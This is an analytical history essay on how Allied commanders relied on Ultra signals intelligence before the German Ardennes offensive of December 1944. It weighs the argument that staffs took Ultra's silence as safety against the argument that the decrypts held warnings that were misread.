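# Allied reliance on Ultra decrypts and the surprises that came when Ultra was silent

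## Ultra and the German attack of December 1944

Ultra was the intelligence that Britain and the United States drew from enemy radio messages in high-grade ciphers during the Second World War. Most of the messages were German. "Ultra" was also the security label on the reports, which only a short list of senior officers and intelligence staff could see. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country estate north-west of London that housed the British Government Code and Cypher School during the war, did most of the work on German ciphers, and Americans worked with them from 1943. Both governments kept Ultra secret until the 1970s, so the early histories of the war describe its effects without mentioning it.

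On 16 December 1944 three German armies attacked through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Belgium and Luxembourg along the German border, and surprised the thin American line there. The commanders behind that line, up to General Dwight Eisenhower at SHAEF, the supreme Allied headquarters, had been receiving Ultra reports every day, and these were authentic and usually right. Some historians blame the commanders' confidence in Ultra, while others hold that the decrypts contained warnings that the staffs misread. Both explanations depend on how German messages became reports for commanders and where information could be lost along the way.

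### From a German transmitter to a general's desk

The German army, navy and air force enciphered most of their important radio messages on Enigma, a portable machine whose rotors turned each typed letter into another letter and shifted with every keystroke. Sender and receiver had to set their machines alike, so each network of stations shared a list of settings, which normally changed every day. Bletchley called the settings of one network a key. The codebreakers had to break each network's key separately, so solving an air force key did not let them read messages that an army headquarters had sent in its own key.

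The Allies had sources besides Enigma. Berlin communicated with its army groups and armies over enciphered teleprinter links, which the British nicknamed Fish. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), a lecture by a historian who had worked at Bletchley, explains that these links were so valuable because they carried orders, situation reports and statements of intention from the highest level, while most Enigma traffic passed at army level and below. American decrypts of Japanese messages, known as Magic, included the reports that Ambassador Oshima sent to Tokyo from Berlin.

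Ultra depended on the Germans using radio. Orders sent by telephone, cable or courier never reached Bletchley, and a headquarters with good landlines had little reason to transmit. Hinsley notes that Ultra gave the Allies no help in judging German strength in France until the end of 1943, because German forces there still used landlines. Howe's *American Signal Intelligence in Northwest Africa and Western Europe* (2010) describes the same pattern on the fronts of 1944. When the front was static, wire carried a larger share of the traffic and signallers kept to their security rules; when armies moved, they had to use radio. The destruction of German landlines helped keep the volume of Ultra high from the summer of 1944 to the end of the war. The Allies therefore heard most from an army in retreat and least from one using its own landlines while it prepared to attack. Radio silence, which forbids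 units to transmit or holds them to a minimum, deliberately reduced what the Allies could intercept.

Operators at listening stations in Britain and near the fronts wrote down the Morse they heard. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, the British stations alone took in about 17,000 messages, according to Howe. Transmissions that were too faint, or that nobody was tuned to, went unrecorded. If nobody could read a recorded message, analysts might still infer something from who was transmitting, when, how much and from where. This method, called traffic analysis, can locate a headquarters but not reveal the orders in its messages.

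The codebreakers then had to find the day's key. They guessed a stretch of the original German, often a routine phrase, and ran electromechanical machines called bombes through the possible settings to find those that fitted the guess. Heavy traffic gave them more to work with. For 9 June they recovered three of the four main army keys, though Howe adds that this gave no assurance of reading army messages without delay; air force messages were easier to get. Some keys went unsolved for months. In the autumn of 1942 the U-boats returned to the north Atlantic with a new Enigma key that Bletchley could not read, and Allied losses on the convoy routes rose steeply until the codebreakers solved it in December. Solving a key late could be nearly as bad as not solving it. In the spring of 1942 Bletchley was reading army Enigma from North Africa at least a week behind, and the delay lasted until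 halfway through the battle of Gazala, which the British lost.

Decrypts of German army and air force messages went to Hut 3, the Bletchley section that translated and annotated them and signalled them to the commands. A postwar synthesis of reports by American Ultra officers, now in the files of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes how the recipients saw this work. Hut 3 reported facts and left estimates to others, and only one of the officers objected to this. Their other complaints were minor. When a British adviser wrote that a fuel depot "disposed of" a certain quantity, meaning that it had the fuel on hand, some American readers misunderstood. Signals also sometimes gave a map reference without explaining whether it came from the German text or was an adviser's informed guess.

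Hut 3 also chose who received what. It withheld some kinds of material, especially "strategic" items, from armies and the tactical air commands that supported them. Those headquarters relied on summaries from the army group above them for the wider picture, so an army commander could lack information that the Allies already had.

Special Liaison Units, which were small, mostly British detachments, received the enciphered signals by radio at each headquarters and deciphered them. Those at army headquarters had to use the one-time pad, a sheet of random key that sender and receiver use once and destroy. It was very secure but slow. A detachment with a cipher machine could handle at least three times the traffic, and errors caused by bad weather were harder to correct on a pad. The rule dated from North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun an army headquarters. It stayed in force after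 that danger had passed, so in 1944 the stations nearest the fighting had the slower equipment. The units normally delivered signals four times a day, and the most urgent ones at once. But where an army and its air command shared one detachment, some officers could collect their signals only once a day.

At an American headquarters the signals went to the Ultra representative, a post that General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, had defined in a letter to Eisenhower in March 1944. The representative was to evaluate Ultra, present it to the commander and the few others on the list, help combine it with other intelligence, and see that nobody used it in a way that gave away the source. Some 28 officers held the job in Europe. Two were regular soldiers, and lawyers were by far the largest group among the rest. They trained at Bletchley, and several later thought their background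 had been inadequate. The typical representative worked long hours seven days a week with no relief. One of them said it was easy to lose touch with what other sources were producing and to fall into "the conviction that Ultra will provide all needed intelligence".

The last step was a briefing of 15 to 30 minutes, usually given every morning just before or after the ordinary intelligence briefing. At General Omar Bradley's 12th Army Group, a unit with the cover name "Estimates and Appreciation Group" gave it in a trailer next to that of the G-2, the head of the intelligence staff. The representative went through the main items of the past 24 hours and occasionally presented a special study. Because the briefing covered what had come in, a network that had gone quiet or a key that had not been broken went unmentioned unless somebody thought to raise it.

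Ultra normally went no lower than an army headquarters, but a representative could pass its substance down to corps and divisions as speculation, and could remove from ordinary reports whatever Ultra had shown to be wrong. The NSA synthesis calls Ultra "the guide and the censor" for conclusions from other intelligence, and rates this role above its value as a separate source of operational information. The practice was sensible when the decrypts bore on the question, but when they contained nothing relevant, officers had to judge the other sources without the check they had grown used to.

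### Why commanders trusted it

Accuracy and coverage both help in judging a source like Ultra. Accuracy is the share of its reports that are true, and coverage is the share of important events it would report if they happened. A source can have high accuracy and low coverage. Its users can check accuracy every day by seeing whether the reports come true, but they can learn very little about coverage from the reports themselves.

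Ultra's record for accuracy was excellent. In August 1942 Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's German and Italian army was inside Egypt. From 17 August Ultra gave the British the approximate date and the exact operational plan of the offensive that Rommel launched at Alam Halfa at the end of the month. Hinsley notes that the British still failed to defeat Rommel in the field. Rommel broke off the battle on 2 September because a British campaign against Axis supply ships, also guided by Ultra, had destroyed 33 per cent of the cargo and 41 per cent of the fuel sent to Africa in the second half of August.

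The Allies landed at Anzio, on the Italian coast, in January 1944. In February Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in Italy, set out to destroy the beachhead. Ultra revealed the time, direction and scale of his counter-attack in advance. Hinsley thinks Ultra was rarely decisive once fighting had begun in Sicily and Italy, but he makes an exception for Anzio, where he credits the warning with saving the beachhead.

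Before the Normandy landings the Allies needed to know which German divisions, especially armoured ones, could reach the beaches in the first days. Ultra began to help early in 1944, when the Germans introduced new ciphers in the West. In March Bletchley broke the teleprinter link between Berlin and Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander-in-chief in the West, and decrypts of Japanese reports from Berlin provided further information. By June the Allies counted 58 German divisions in the west. Hinsley finds their estimate of the number, identity and location of these divisions accurate in all but two items of operational importance.

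Hinsley describes two gaps in Allied intelligence before the Normandy landings, and both were costly. Ultra had shown in mid-May that the 21st Panzer Division, an armoured formation, had moved to the area of Caen, but no source gave its exact position. Hinsley judges that this was the decisive reason the Allies failed to take the city on the first or second day. The Allies also did not expect to find the 352nd Infantry Division, a good and partly mobile formation, on the coast itself, where it delayed the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. Both gaps came from missing information rather than false decrypts. Hinsley says the Allies knew the rest from Ultra "and thus knew for certain", which is typical of how Ultra's users regarded it.

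Smaller demonstrations of Ultra's accuracy won over headquarters that were new to it. When the Ultra representative joined the US Ninth Army in Brittany, other sources put the German garrison of Brest at about half the strength that Ultra indicated. Within a week, a count of prisoners confirmed Ultra's figure, and the staff were receptive to the representative from then on.

The US Seventh Army went further and acted on the absence of a warning from Ultra. Two days after landing in southern France in August 1944, its commander, General Alexander Patch, learned from Ultra that the Germans were withdrawing. He had to decide how hard to pursue them while his right flank lay open towards the Alps. According to the NSA synthesis, Ultra gave no indication that the Germans on that flank would do anything but defend, so Patch ordered the pursuit. The retreating German army fought its way out but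 lost all its heavy equipment. The absence of a report was good evidence in this case, most likely because a German army in full retreat had to communicate by radio, which the attackers of December would not have to do.

The largest claims for Ultra concern the Atlantic. Bletchley read the naval Enigma with little delay from June 1941 to the end of January 1942, and the Admiralty used the decrypts to steer convoys around the U-boats. Average monthly sinkings fell from 282,000 tons in the four months to the end of June to 120,000 tons in the second half of the year. By one calculation that Hinsley cites, this saved about 350 ships. Hinsley argues that Ultra shortened the war but did not win it by itself. Without it, he suggests, the invasion of France might have had to wait until 1946. He acknowledges that this is counterfactual history, but those who had used Ultra from Egypt to Normandy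 were already impressed by what it had done.

### The German preparations

Hitler conceived the Ardennes offensive at the beginning or in the middle of September 1944, according to *The Winter Counteroffensives*, a chapter of an official US Army history. The plan was to destroy the Allied forces north of a line from Antwerp through Brussels to Bastogne. The standard account of the preparations is *The Ardennes* (Cole, 2000), the US Army's official history of the battle. The Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge* reproduces its text. Cole had access to German documents and the written recollections of many German commanders.

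Hitler personally named the officers who could know about the offensive. At the two headquarters that would command it, Rundstedt's and that of Field Marshal Walter Model's Army Group B, these were the two field marshals and, on each staff, the chief of staff, the operations officer, the quartermaster and one aide. Each of them swore secrecy, often several times, and signed a statement accepting the death penalty for any breach. Rundstedt's few planners kept a separate war diary, without a secretary, and left the offensive out of the regular one. Liaison officers carried the correspondence between headquarters while security agents watched them constantly. These officers could not fly, because in 1940 a plane carrying two officers with the plan for the attack on France had made a forced landing in Belgium. Security men also monitored every telephone and teleprinter line around the clock.

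These precautions appear to have been aimed at spies and gossip. Cole traces them to Hitler's security order of January 1940, which had proved effective before the invasion of France. They were just as effective against codebreakers, because orders delivered by hand produced no radio messages to intercept.

Hundreds of officers still had to move the troops. Most of them believed a cover story called "The Defensive Battle in the West", according to which the divisions leaving the line would form a reserve to defend the Ruhr and the Palatinate. In the last days before the attack, German field commanders grew bitter that the high command would not release those reserves to them. The Germans also fed the story to spies and neutrals, but commanders who believed it would have repeated the false purpose in their own messages, so an Allied reader could have been misled by an authentic German message.

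The Germans massed troops in two areas and let the Allies see one of the build-ups. The Sixth Panzer Army made little effort to hide the four armoured divisions it assembled around Cologne, east of the Aachen front where the Americans were attacking. Troops moved by day, engineers repaired roads, extra anti-aircraft batteries fired at Allied planes, and radio traffic increased accordingly. On 20 November the Germans invented an army, the Twenty-Fifth, with ten imaginary or borrowed divisions. All of this suggested a force that would counter-attack once the Americans broke through towards the Rhine.

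Farther south, in the Eifel, the wooded upland on the German side of the Ardennes, the Germans by contrast hid their preparations. They imposed a radio blackout on the assembly area and exempted only the units already facing the Americans, so that radio traffic from the front sounded the same as it had for weeks. Trains and columns moved in darkness. Only guns already in the line could fire registration shots, and only a few a day. Formations from outside could not come within twelve miles of the front until Hitler gave the order for final assembly. On the last three nights, horses pulled the guns forward with straw around the wheels, as in 1918, while aircraft flew low over the American listening posts to cover the noise. Commanders took Alsatians and men from other border regions out of the forward units as likely deserters. Only five men deserted on the whole Western Front in the first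 twelve days of December.

Under this cover, the main assembly area received 1,502 troop trains and about 500 supply trains between 9 September and 15 December, and its railways unloaded 144,735 tons of supplies. Corps and division commanders learned their tasks in the first week of December, and the troops were told the night before the attack.

The US VIII Corps under Major General Troy Middleton faced the Germans with 68,822 officers and men on 16 December. It held about 85 miles of front with three infantry divisions and part of an armoured one, roughly three times the width that American doctrine allowed for such a force. The 4th and 28th Infantry Divisions were there to recover from some 9,000 battle casualties in the Hürtgen Forest. The 106th had just arrived from the United States and finished taking over its positions on 12 December. Eisenhower and Bradley had discussed a German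 attack in this sector in early November and agreed that the enemy would gain nothing from it. The Allies were busy with their own attacks elsewhere. The neighbouring V Corps began attacking towards the Roer dams on 13 December, and the US Third Army was to attack on the Saar on the 19th.

Some signs of the build-up reached the Allies, a few of them through Ultra, and Hinsley thought that more careful attention to Ultra might have averted the setback. At the air commanders' conference at SHAEF on 15 December, the operations officer said there was "nothing to report" on the VIII Corps front.

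### The attack and its cost

The bombardment began at 05:30 on 16 December. About two hundred searchlights, aimed at the clouds, lit the way for the first infantry. According to Cole, over 200,000 German combat troops had gathered in the forward assembly area. That day the Germans attacked on a sixty-mile front with five armoured divisions, twelve and two-thirds infantry divisions, about 500 medium tanks and 1,900 guns and rocket launchers. The Americans in their path, including Middleton's men and the 99th Infantry Division of V Corps, had four and two-thirds divisions with an effective strength of about 83,000, along with 242 Sherman tanks, 182 tank destroyers and 394 guns. German infantry outnumbered American by about three to one overall and by six to one where the Germans concentrated their forces.

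The Americans were slow to recognize the attack. At 09:15, almost four hours after German guns opened fire, the staff of 12th Army Group began Bradley's morning briefing. They cited one report of unusual traffic noise opposite VIII Corps as confirmation that the Germans were relieving a division there.

The Germans broke the line in several places on the first day but immediately fell behind schedule. In the north they made no headway at Monschau, and the American defence there narrowed their front. In the centre they took seven or eight hours to build bridges, instead of the planned three or four. An armoured column under Joachim Peiper broke through at four in the morning on 17 December and reached Stavelot that night, where it had to halt. Hitler's staff had reportedly hoped to have tanks at the river Meuse within 48 hours, and Model's plan allowed four days. The Germans advanced fastest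 on 18 and 19 December, but by then American reinforcements were on the road. The defenders of St. Vith blocked one road junction for about a week. At Bastogne an airborne division and some armour held another while the Germans surrounded them.

Bad weather had kept Allied aircraft off the battlefield for most of the first week. When it cleared on 23 December, fighter-bombers attacked German supply columns that were already short of fuel because the trucks could not bring it forward. On 26 December General George Patton's Third Army, which had turned north from the Saar, broke through to Bastogne. That evening Model's chief of staff judged that the offensive had reached a culminating point, and Cole dates the loss of the German initiative to the same day. The Germans had advanced about sixty miles at the deepest point, and none of their units crossed the Meuse.

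Ultra had one more success during the battle, when decrypts gave strong indications of a German air attack on the airfields of the American IX Tactical Air Command. Its commander had preferred to rely on offensive operations, but the warnings persuaded the command to put up patrols at dawn. When German fighters came over two of its fields on 1 January 1945, American planes were already in the air and the Germans lost heavily. Howe records that raids on other airfields in Belgium the same day destroyed many Allied aircraft on the ground.

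On 3 January, the Allies began their own attack to remove the salient. By 25 January, when the battle ended according to Dabrowski's *Battle of the Bulge Ends*, they had pushed the Germans back to their starting line.

American returns for 16 December to 2 January, which Cole considers probably incomplete, list 41,315 battle casualties: 4,138 known dead, 20,231 wounded and 16,946 missing. The Germans destroyed one American infantry division as a unit and badly crippled two more. The First and Third Armies lost 471 medium tanks in the second half of December. For the whole battle, Dabrowski gives about 80,000 Allied casualties and about 100,000 German. The German figure is an estimate. Cole considers German losses in the offensive impossible to determine, because the only general indication is railway records showing some 67,000 men evacuated from Model's area in December, including the sick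 and some of the wounded from earlier fighting near Aachen.

The Allies could replace their losses, and most of the American equipment was back to strength within a fortnight, but Germany could not replace its own. Of the armoured vehicles its factories delivered in November and December, 2,277 went to the Western Front and only 919 to the East. Hitler waited until 8 January to start moving the Sixth Panzer Army east, and the Red Army opened its winter offensive on 12 January.

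## The view that commanders mistook Ultra's silence for safety

Omar Bradley commanded the army group that the Germans surprised in the Ardennes. In his second memoir, *A General's Life*, co-written with Clay Blair and published in 1983, two years after Bradley's death, he put much of the blame for the surprise on how intelligence staffs had used Ultra. *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain* (Van Doren, 2005), a conference paper on the failure at 12th Army Group, quotes the passage to refute it.

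Bradley wrote that "our intelligence community had come to rely far too heavily on Ultra", neglecting other sources, and that Ultra "had become virtually infallible". He noted that Ultra depended on intercepting radio, which the German army by then needed less because it more often used secure landlines. It "apparently did not occur" to the staffs, he wrote, that the Germans could plan and launch an operation in complete radio and telephone silence.

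If Bradley was right, the staffs assumed, perhaps without spelling it out, that a large attack would show up in the decrypts, and concluded that none was coming because none had shown up. That assumption was fairly safe against an army in retreat, but it failed in December, when the Germans prepared their attack under radio silence.

### Why the staffs ranked Ultra first

Officers had good reason to rank Ultra above every other source. *The Intelligence Revolution* (Hitchcock, 1991) includes a 1988 lecture in which Hinsley, the Bletchley historian, called signals intelligence the most prolific and reliable source of the war. From the end of 1942 the Allies read 3,000 to 4,000 German signals a day. Hinsley added that this material let them get the most out of their other sources and make up for their defects.

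The NSA synthesis of reports by Ultra officers describes an example from Normandy. A captured German fighter pilot told interrogators that his unit flew from near a town called Essay. The intelligence officer of an American air wing, who was not cleared for Ultra, knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay at once. The Ultra representative at the command above him remembered a decrypt that placed German fighters at Essay and Lonrai. He also knew from Ultra that the Germans had trenched and ploughed the field at Lessay. The command advised against the raid and sent aircraft to photograph the area the pilot had described. Officers who went through a few such episodes would learn to check prisoners' accounts against Ultra, but seldom the reverse. Yet the photographs also showed a third airstrip, at Barville, that no decrypt had yet mentioned.

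Some users had learned to take comfort when Ultra reported nothing. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* (1978), describes this in the Allied deception campaigns, which fed false plans to the Germans. If the Germans had begun to doubt a false plan, their messages might well have shown it, so a lack of such messages suggested that the deception was working. Deutsch, who had headed a research mission in Germany for the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service, also argues that the Germans very rarely surprised the Western Allies after 1940, counting only some of Rommel's attacks in Africa and the one in the Ardennes. For years, then, a commander who had received no warning from Ultra had usually been right not to worry. Deutsch thinks that Hitler unknowingly cancelled out Ultra in December with his radio ban, and that the silence should itself have alerted the Allies.

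### The reports that Pogue collated

Forrest Pogue, the army historian who wrote *The Winter Counteroffensives* (1954), made the same charge three years before Bradley's memoir appeared. He gave examples in *The Ardennes Campaign*, a talk to an association of NSA analysts on 16 December 1980, and suggested that the talk could count as a study of how "undue reliance on intercept material" made people forget how to use conventional intelligence.

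Pogue had begun studying the subject in 1946 and 1947, with a full-time assistant to read the files. He asked for the G-2 report of every unit, from special battalions up to the supreme commander, between 1 September and 16 December 1944. The assistant was to collate them so that Pogue could see what the Allies knew at intervals of a week or ten days before the attack. He was astonished to find that prisoners, patrols, air reconnaissance, spies and people living near the Ardennes had together provided a good picture of what the Germans were doing.

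The staffs explained away the evidence of a build-up. Pogue said that a representative had been giving them the intelligence from Ultra for months, and that they had stopped analysing conventional sources carefully. Because Ultra contained nothing about a build-up, they tended to feel that there was none. He gave three examples, each of which can be compared with the staff estimates he had quoted in 1954.

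From September onwards the Allies noticed German units moving into the Ardennes sector, and concluded that these were replacing other units on their way out. The Americans were also rotating units there, sending new divisions to get used to the front before a real battle. In the week ending 3 December SHAEF spotted tanks moving from the Rhine towards Bitburg, in the Eifel, but the arrivals seemed to balance the withdrawals. The First Army staff wrote of "a definite pattern for the seasoning of newly-formed divisions" opposite VIII Corps. Six days before the attack, the VIII Corps staff took the practice as a sign that the enemy wanted the sector to stay quiet. In fact only some of the German units were leaving, and the others stayed for the offensive.

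The Allies also learned that the German command had issued strict orders to save petrol, and concluded that the Germans were about to run out. In mid-November, belief in fuel shortages and the expected bad weather eased fears of anything worse than a spoiling attack, a limited blow to upset Allied preparations. The Germans were saving petrol for the offensive. The Allies were partly right, since German columns did run short during the battle, but the staffs wrongly assumed that an army with little fuel would not attempt a large attack.

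The new panzer army was much harder to overlook. Hitler had ordered the formation of the Sixth Panzer Army on 13 September with a counter-offensive in mind, and over the next ten days he pulled two panzer corps out of battle to join it. By 1 October SHAEF's intelligence staff expected a panzer army to emerge in support of Army Group B. By the end of the first week of November a deserter had told the Allies that the armoured units re-forming in Westphalia belonged to the Sixth Panzer Army. SHAEF also noticed that it had heard nothing of the Fifth Panzer Army for some weeks. By mid-November its staff were writing of a "truly colossal effort", in which the Germans had formed or rebuilt at least five panzer and five parachute divisions.

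The staffs considered that this force might be meant for a spoiling attack, but mostly expected the Germans to hold its tanks back until the Allies advanced towards the Ruhr and then counter-attack. By 20 November they agreed that the Sixth Panzer Army was west of the Rhine to defend the line of the river Roer. German commanders had told their own officers much the same as a cover story. Bradley was not alarmed, and told General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, that he would prefer a German counter-attack in November, because German soldiers would be easier to kill if they came out of their holes.

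Pogue said that the Allies were reading such signs backwards, on the theory that "if an attack was imminent Ultra would have told us". This would explain how trained officers could collect so many signs and keep reaching the same wrong answer. Each sign fitted a German defence about as well as an attack, so the staffs needed other evidence to choose between them. A decrypted attack order would have settled it. If officers believed that Ultra would have produced one, they could take its absence as evidence of defence every time, without ever asking what the signs meant together.

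Pogue compared the Ardennes with the German attack farther south on 31 December, when the Allies had some information from Ultra and were better prepared. But by then, two weeks into the Ardennes offensive, nobody needed much persuading that the Germans could still attack, so the comparison is weak evidence about Ultra's effect.

### What the Ultra officers wrote in 1945

Pogue and Bradley were looking back over more than thirty years. The American Ultra representative who warned against losing touch with other sources and expecting Ultra to supply everything wrote soon after the German surrender in May 1945, for readers who already knew about Ultra. He compared the two errors to Scylla and Charybdis, the monsters Odysseus had to steer between. He blamed inertia for the habit of letting Ultra take the place of analysis. Ultra, he wrote, was one source among several and not "a neatly packaged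 replacement for tedious work with other evidence".

Most of the representatives agreed that they had to study everything. They read all the papers that passed through the G-2's situation room and consulted the teams that questioned prisoners. But their working conditions made this harder. They kept Ultra in guarded tents, vans or trailers that only cleared officers could enter, and used cover titles to put off curious colleagues. According to the synthesis, treating Ultra as "a separate profession" held back intelligence work generally.

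This evidence carries weight because the writers gained nothing by admitting, in papers the public would not see, a fault to which they themselves were prone. The evidence is also general. The warning does not mention the Ardennes, and the ten typical cases of Ultra's use that the compilers chose are all successes. The warning's author knew about the surprise in the Ardennes by then, and it may have prompted him to write as he did.

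### Bradley's and Sibert's interest in the explanation

Bradley had more to gain. Before Ultra became public, he accepted the blame for the surprise but, according to Van Doren, also excused himself by describing a "calculated gamble" and an "insane opponent". George Marshall did not believe there had been a gamble. After going over the reasons he had heard for the thin line in the Ardennes, he asked Pogue to switch off the tape recorder, then said he thought these reasons were hindsight and the Germans had simply surprised Eisenhower and Bradley.

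Secrecy kept Bradley from citing Ultra until the 1970s, so the delay does not prove that he made the explanation up. But he did change his account after other people's disclosures had given him a better one, and the new account moved the blame from the commander to the "intelligence community". Bradley had attended the Ultra briefing at his headquarters each morning and given his own view of the situation in the discussion that followed.

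Brigadier General Edwin Sibert, Bradley's G-2, had privately offered a version of this explanation long before. When Pogue sent the draft of his 1954 history to the intelligence chiefs, Sibert objected strongly and asked about Pogue's clearance, which was not high enough. Sibert told Pogue that he would face a court martial if he explained, but that Pogue would not hold him responsible if he could. He said his staff had stopped getting some information that it used to have. Sibert's wartime deputy, by then at the CIA, telephoned to confirm this.

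Pogue guessed that the missing source was spies. In the history, he wrote only that the Allies no longer had "certain other types of intelligence" that had been available in France and Belgium, and he did not withdraw his criticism. As Pogue told Smith, then head of the CIA, the generals still had the other information and had not given it to the commanders.

Sibert's plea shows that the connection with Ultra predates 1974, but he was not making Bradley's argument. Losing a source excuses an intelligence officer, whereas depending on it too much is his own fault. Pogue accepted that Sibert had lost a source and used the loss as evidence of over-reliance.

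Bradley's claim that nobody imagined an attack prepared in silence is wrong, at least about his own headquarters. On 27 October two German divisions surprised the Allies in the Peel Marshes in the Netherlands. Bradley's intelligence staff, under Sibert, analysed that attack in an annex to their report of 17 November, a month before the Ardennes offensive. The annex, which Van Doren quotes, concluded that the Germans had massed two divisions and up to fifty tanks close to the line "without any of our sources becoming aware of it". It recommended alert listening posts and aggressive patrols, and warned that the enemy could not be trusted to attack "according to the 'book'". The staff may have had only local attacks in mind, since two divisions are far fewer than the force that came in December. Ultra had also not gone quiet in general. Van Doren, citing the Hut 3 veteran Ralph Bennett, puts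 the traffic to the commands about the western front at 40 to 50 signals a day that autumn and winter, some of which pointed to an attack.

Pogue's evidence has a different weakness. His assistant collated G-2 reports that circulated among officers not cleared for Ultra, so the reports' writers could not mention Ultra or say that they expected it to warn of an attack. The reports prove that the Allies had the signs and misread them. Pogue inferred that Ultra was the cause, and he did so after he had learned what the secret source was. Officers could have discussed Ultra freely in oral briefings, but those briefings left few or no records.

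Pogue also gave reasons for the misreadings that had nothing to do with Ultra. Allied officers thought the war was nearly over. They assumed the Germans would not attack in conditions where the Allies would not. They believed the cautious Rundstedt was in charge, although Hitler was. Brigadier E. T. Williams, intelligence chief to Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the army group to the north, reasoned that Hitler might well have tried a surprise before Christmas but that Rundstedt would not. Williams opened his next report "How wrong I was".

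Some of the staffs that misread the German troop movements relied on Ultra much less than others, which allows a rough test of this view. Colonel B. A. Dickson, the G-2 of First Army, disliked intelligence from outside his own headquarters and, by Pogue's account, was no friend of Ultra. VIII Corps did not receive Ultra at all. Both explained the new German divisions as units gaining experience in a quiet sector. The corps could have taken the idea from higher headquarters, where Ultra did shape the summaries, so the test is imperfect. Still, officers who made little or no use of the decrypts accepted this comforting explanation as readily as those who read Ultra daily.

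Van Doren goes too far in the other direction when he argues that the staffs cannot have relied too heavily on Ultra because they had set procedures for combining it with other sources, and because a raw decrypt made little sense without them. A staff can follow such a procedure every morning and still let one source decide every doubtful case, and the man who gave the 1945 warning about inertia had run the procedure himself. Van Doren's explanation is that Bradley was preoccupied with his quarrel with Montgomery over strategy and command. That may explain why Bradley paid little attention to the Ardennes, but not why the staffs at SHAEF, First Army and VIII Corps also mistook a build-up for a rotation of troops.

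## The view that Ultra gave warnings that were misread

Bradley and Pogue both believed that Ultra had supplied next to nothing about the coming attack. Ralph Bennett, who had drafted thousands of the signals as a duty officer in Hut 3, reread them after the British government released the files in the 1970s and disagreed. In *Ultra in the West* (1979), he argued that they gave "ample grounds for questioning the prevailing view" that the Germans would stay quiet until the Allies attacked again. He concluded more broadly that field commanders "more than once seriously mistook the true meaning" of what Hut 3 sent them. The passage is quoted in *Records and Memory* by siginthistorian (2025), a former historian of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

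Van Doren uses Bennett's figures against Bradley. Hut 3 sent more than 11,000 signals to the field commands from October 1944 through January 1945, and about half concerned the western front. Van Doren counts 29 German messages, or groups of messages, about preparations for the offensive between 18 September and 15 December. He adds the Magic decrypts of Ambassador Oshima's reports to Tokyo. Many of the German messages came from the air force and the railways, because the codebreakers seldom solved the main army key in the west.

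### What the decrypts contained

The table lists the most important ones. The dates and contents come from Van Doren, except for the 26 October entry, which comes from the historian Antony Beevor's account of the battle, excerpted on the blog johnshaplin. Barth (1993), in *Battle of the Bulge*, a study by a US Marine officer at the Army War College, describes how the staffs explained the troop movements and the gathering of fighters. Neither Barth nor Van Doren records how the staffs interpreted the requests for reconnaissance or the SS radio silence. For these, the table gives the explanation that an officer expecting a German counter-attack could most easily have reached.

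| Date (1944) | What the Allies read | Reading as an attack | Reading as defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Oshima reports that Hitler told him on 4 September of a "large-scale offensive in the West", to open at the beginning of November | The man who would give the order had announced it | Hitler was reassuring an ally after the defeat in France |
| 18 September to 22 October | Four SS panzer divisions refit in a new Sixth Panzer Army under Sepp Dietrich; Hitler orders the refit himself | Hitler was building a striking force under an aggressive favourite | Battered divisions needed rebuilding, and Germany needed a mobile reserve |
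| 26 October | Hitler orders a special force for the west and wants volunteers who know English and American idiom | Men in disguise would go ahead of an advancing army | Raids and sabotage help a defender too |
| From 3 November | Railway messages give away troop trains and the Sixth Panzer Army's move across the Rhine; Army Group B wants fighters to cover the unloading | An army was assembling near the front | Reserves were moving up to meet the Allied offensive |
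| 16 to 23 November | The Luftwaffe, the German air force, orders and completes a *Jägeraufmarsch*, an assembly of fighters in the west | The Germans had used the same word for the Allied build-up before Normandy | The fighters would cover a counter-attack |
| 20 to 24 November | Oshima reports that Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, still expects an offensive in the west, at no fixed time | The plan of September stood | Ribbentrop was also reassuring an ally |
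| From 24 November | Army Group B asks almost daily for air reconnaissance around Eupen, Malmedy and Houffalize, and from 29 November of the Meuse crossings from Liège to Givet | An attacker needs to know the roads and bridges ahead | A defender wants to see Allied reinforcements coming |
| 2 December | Twelve formations, among them the Führer Escort Brigade, move through the Moselle valley; the high command takes 1,000 trucks from Italy for the Sixth Panzer Army | Hitler would hardly send his own guard to sit in a defensive line | Patton was attacking towards the Saar |
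| 10 December | A message from Jagdkorps II, a fighter command, shows that SS formations are keeping radio silence | Attackers go silent before they strike | The Germans had ordered silence in October merely to move an army headquarters |

No message contained the plan. Only Oshima supplied a date, and it was wrong.

Some of these items are weaker than Bennett and Van Doren suggest. They treat Dietrich's appointment as a sign of an offensive purpose because he was an old Nazi known for driving his troops hard, but such a commander would also suit a reserve waiting to counter-attack. Van Doren notes that about thirty more requests for fighter cover followed the one of 5 November over the next 45 days, and that the unloading areas shifted from around Cologne to places directly east of the Ardennes. The shift matters, but the 45 days run to 20 December, so some of the requests may have been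 made after the battle began, too late to serve as warnings.

The air force messages were ambiguous. On 31 October a fighter unit passed on an order from Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, that crews must be able to convert every fighter into a fighter-bomber within 24 hours. Beevor takes this as a sign of support for ground troops, which it probably was. But Barth cites a message of 21 November in which Göring decided that fighters in the coming operation would fly without bomb racks, which the units should store and keep in good condition. Fighters without bombs could protect an advance or shoot down Allied bombers.

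Van Doren has a better argument, based on what the fighters did not do. The Luftwaffe had recently adopted a plan called the Big Blow, which took fighters from both fronts to concentrate them over Germany against the bombers. The assembly of fighters in the west reversed that plan. Within seven days in December, one fighter command in the central Rhineland grew from 168 aircraft to 340. Yet before 16 December the units gathered in the west neither joined the air defence of Germany nor supported the western front.

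The requests for reconnaissance are the strongest evidence on the list because they concerned particular places. Malmedy and Houffalize are in the Ardennes. Germans who feared an Allied drive on Cologne would have wanted photographs of the country behind Aachen, and perhaps of the bridges at Liège. Givet is much farther south, on the stretch of the Meuse behind the Ardennes. On 8 December the Luftwaffe gave the work to its new Arado 234 jets, which it also needed to watch ports and airfields. According to Barth, the request about the Meuse does not seem to have worried anyone unduly.

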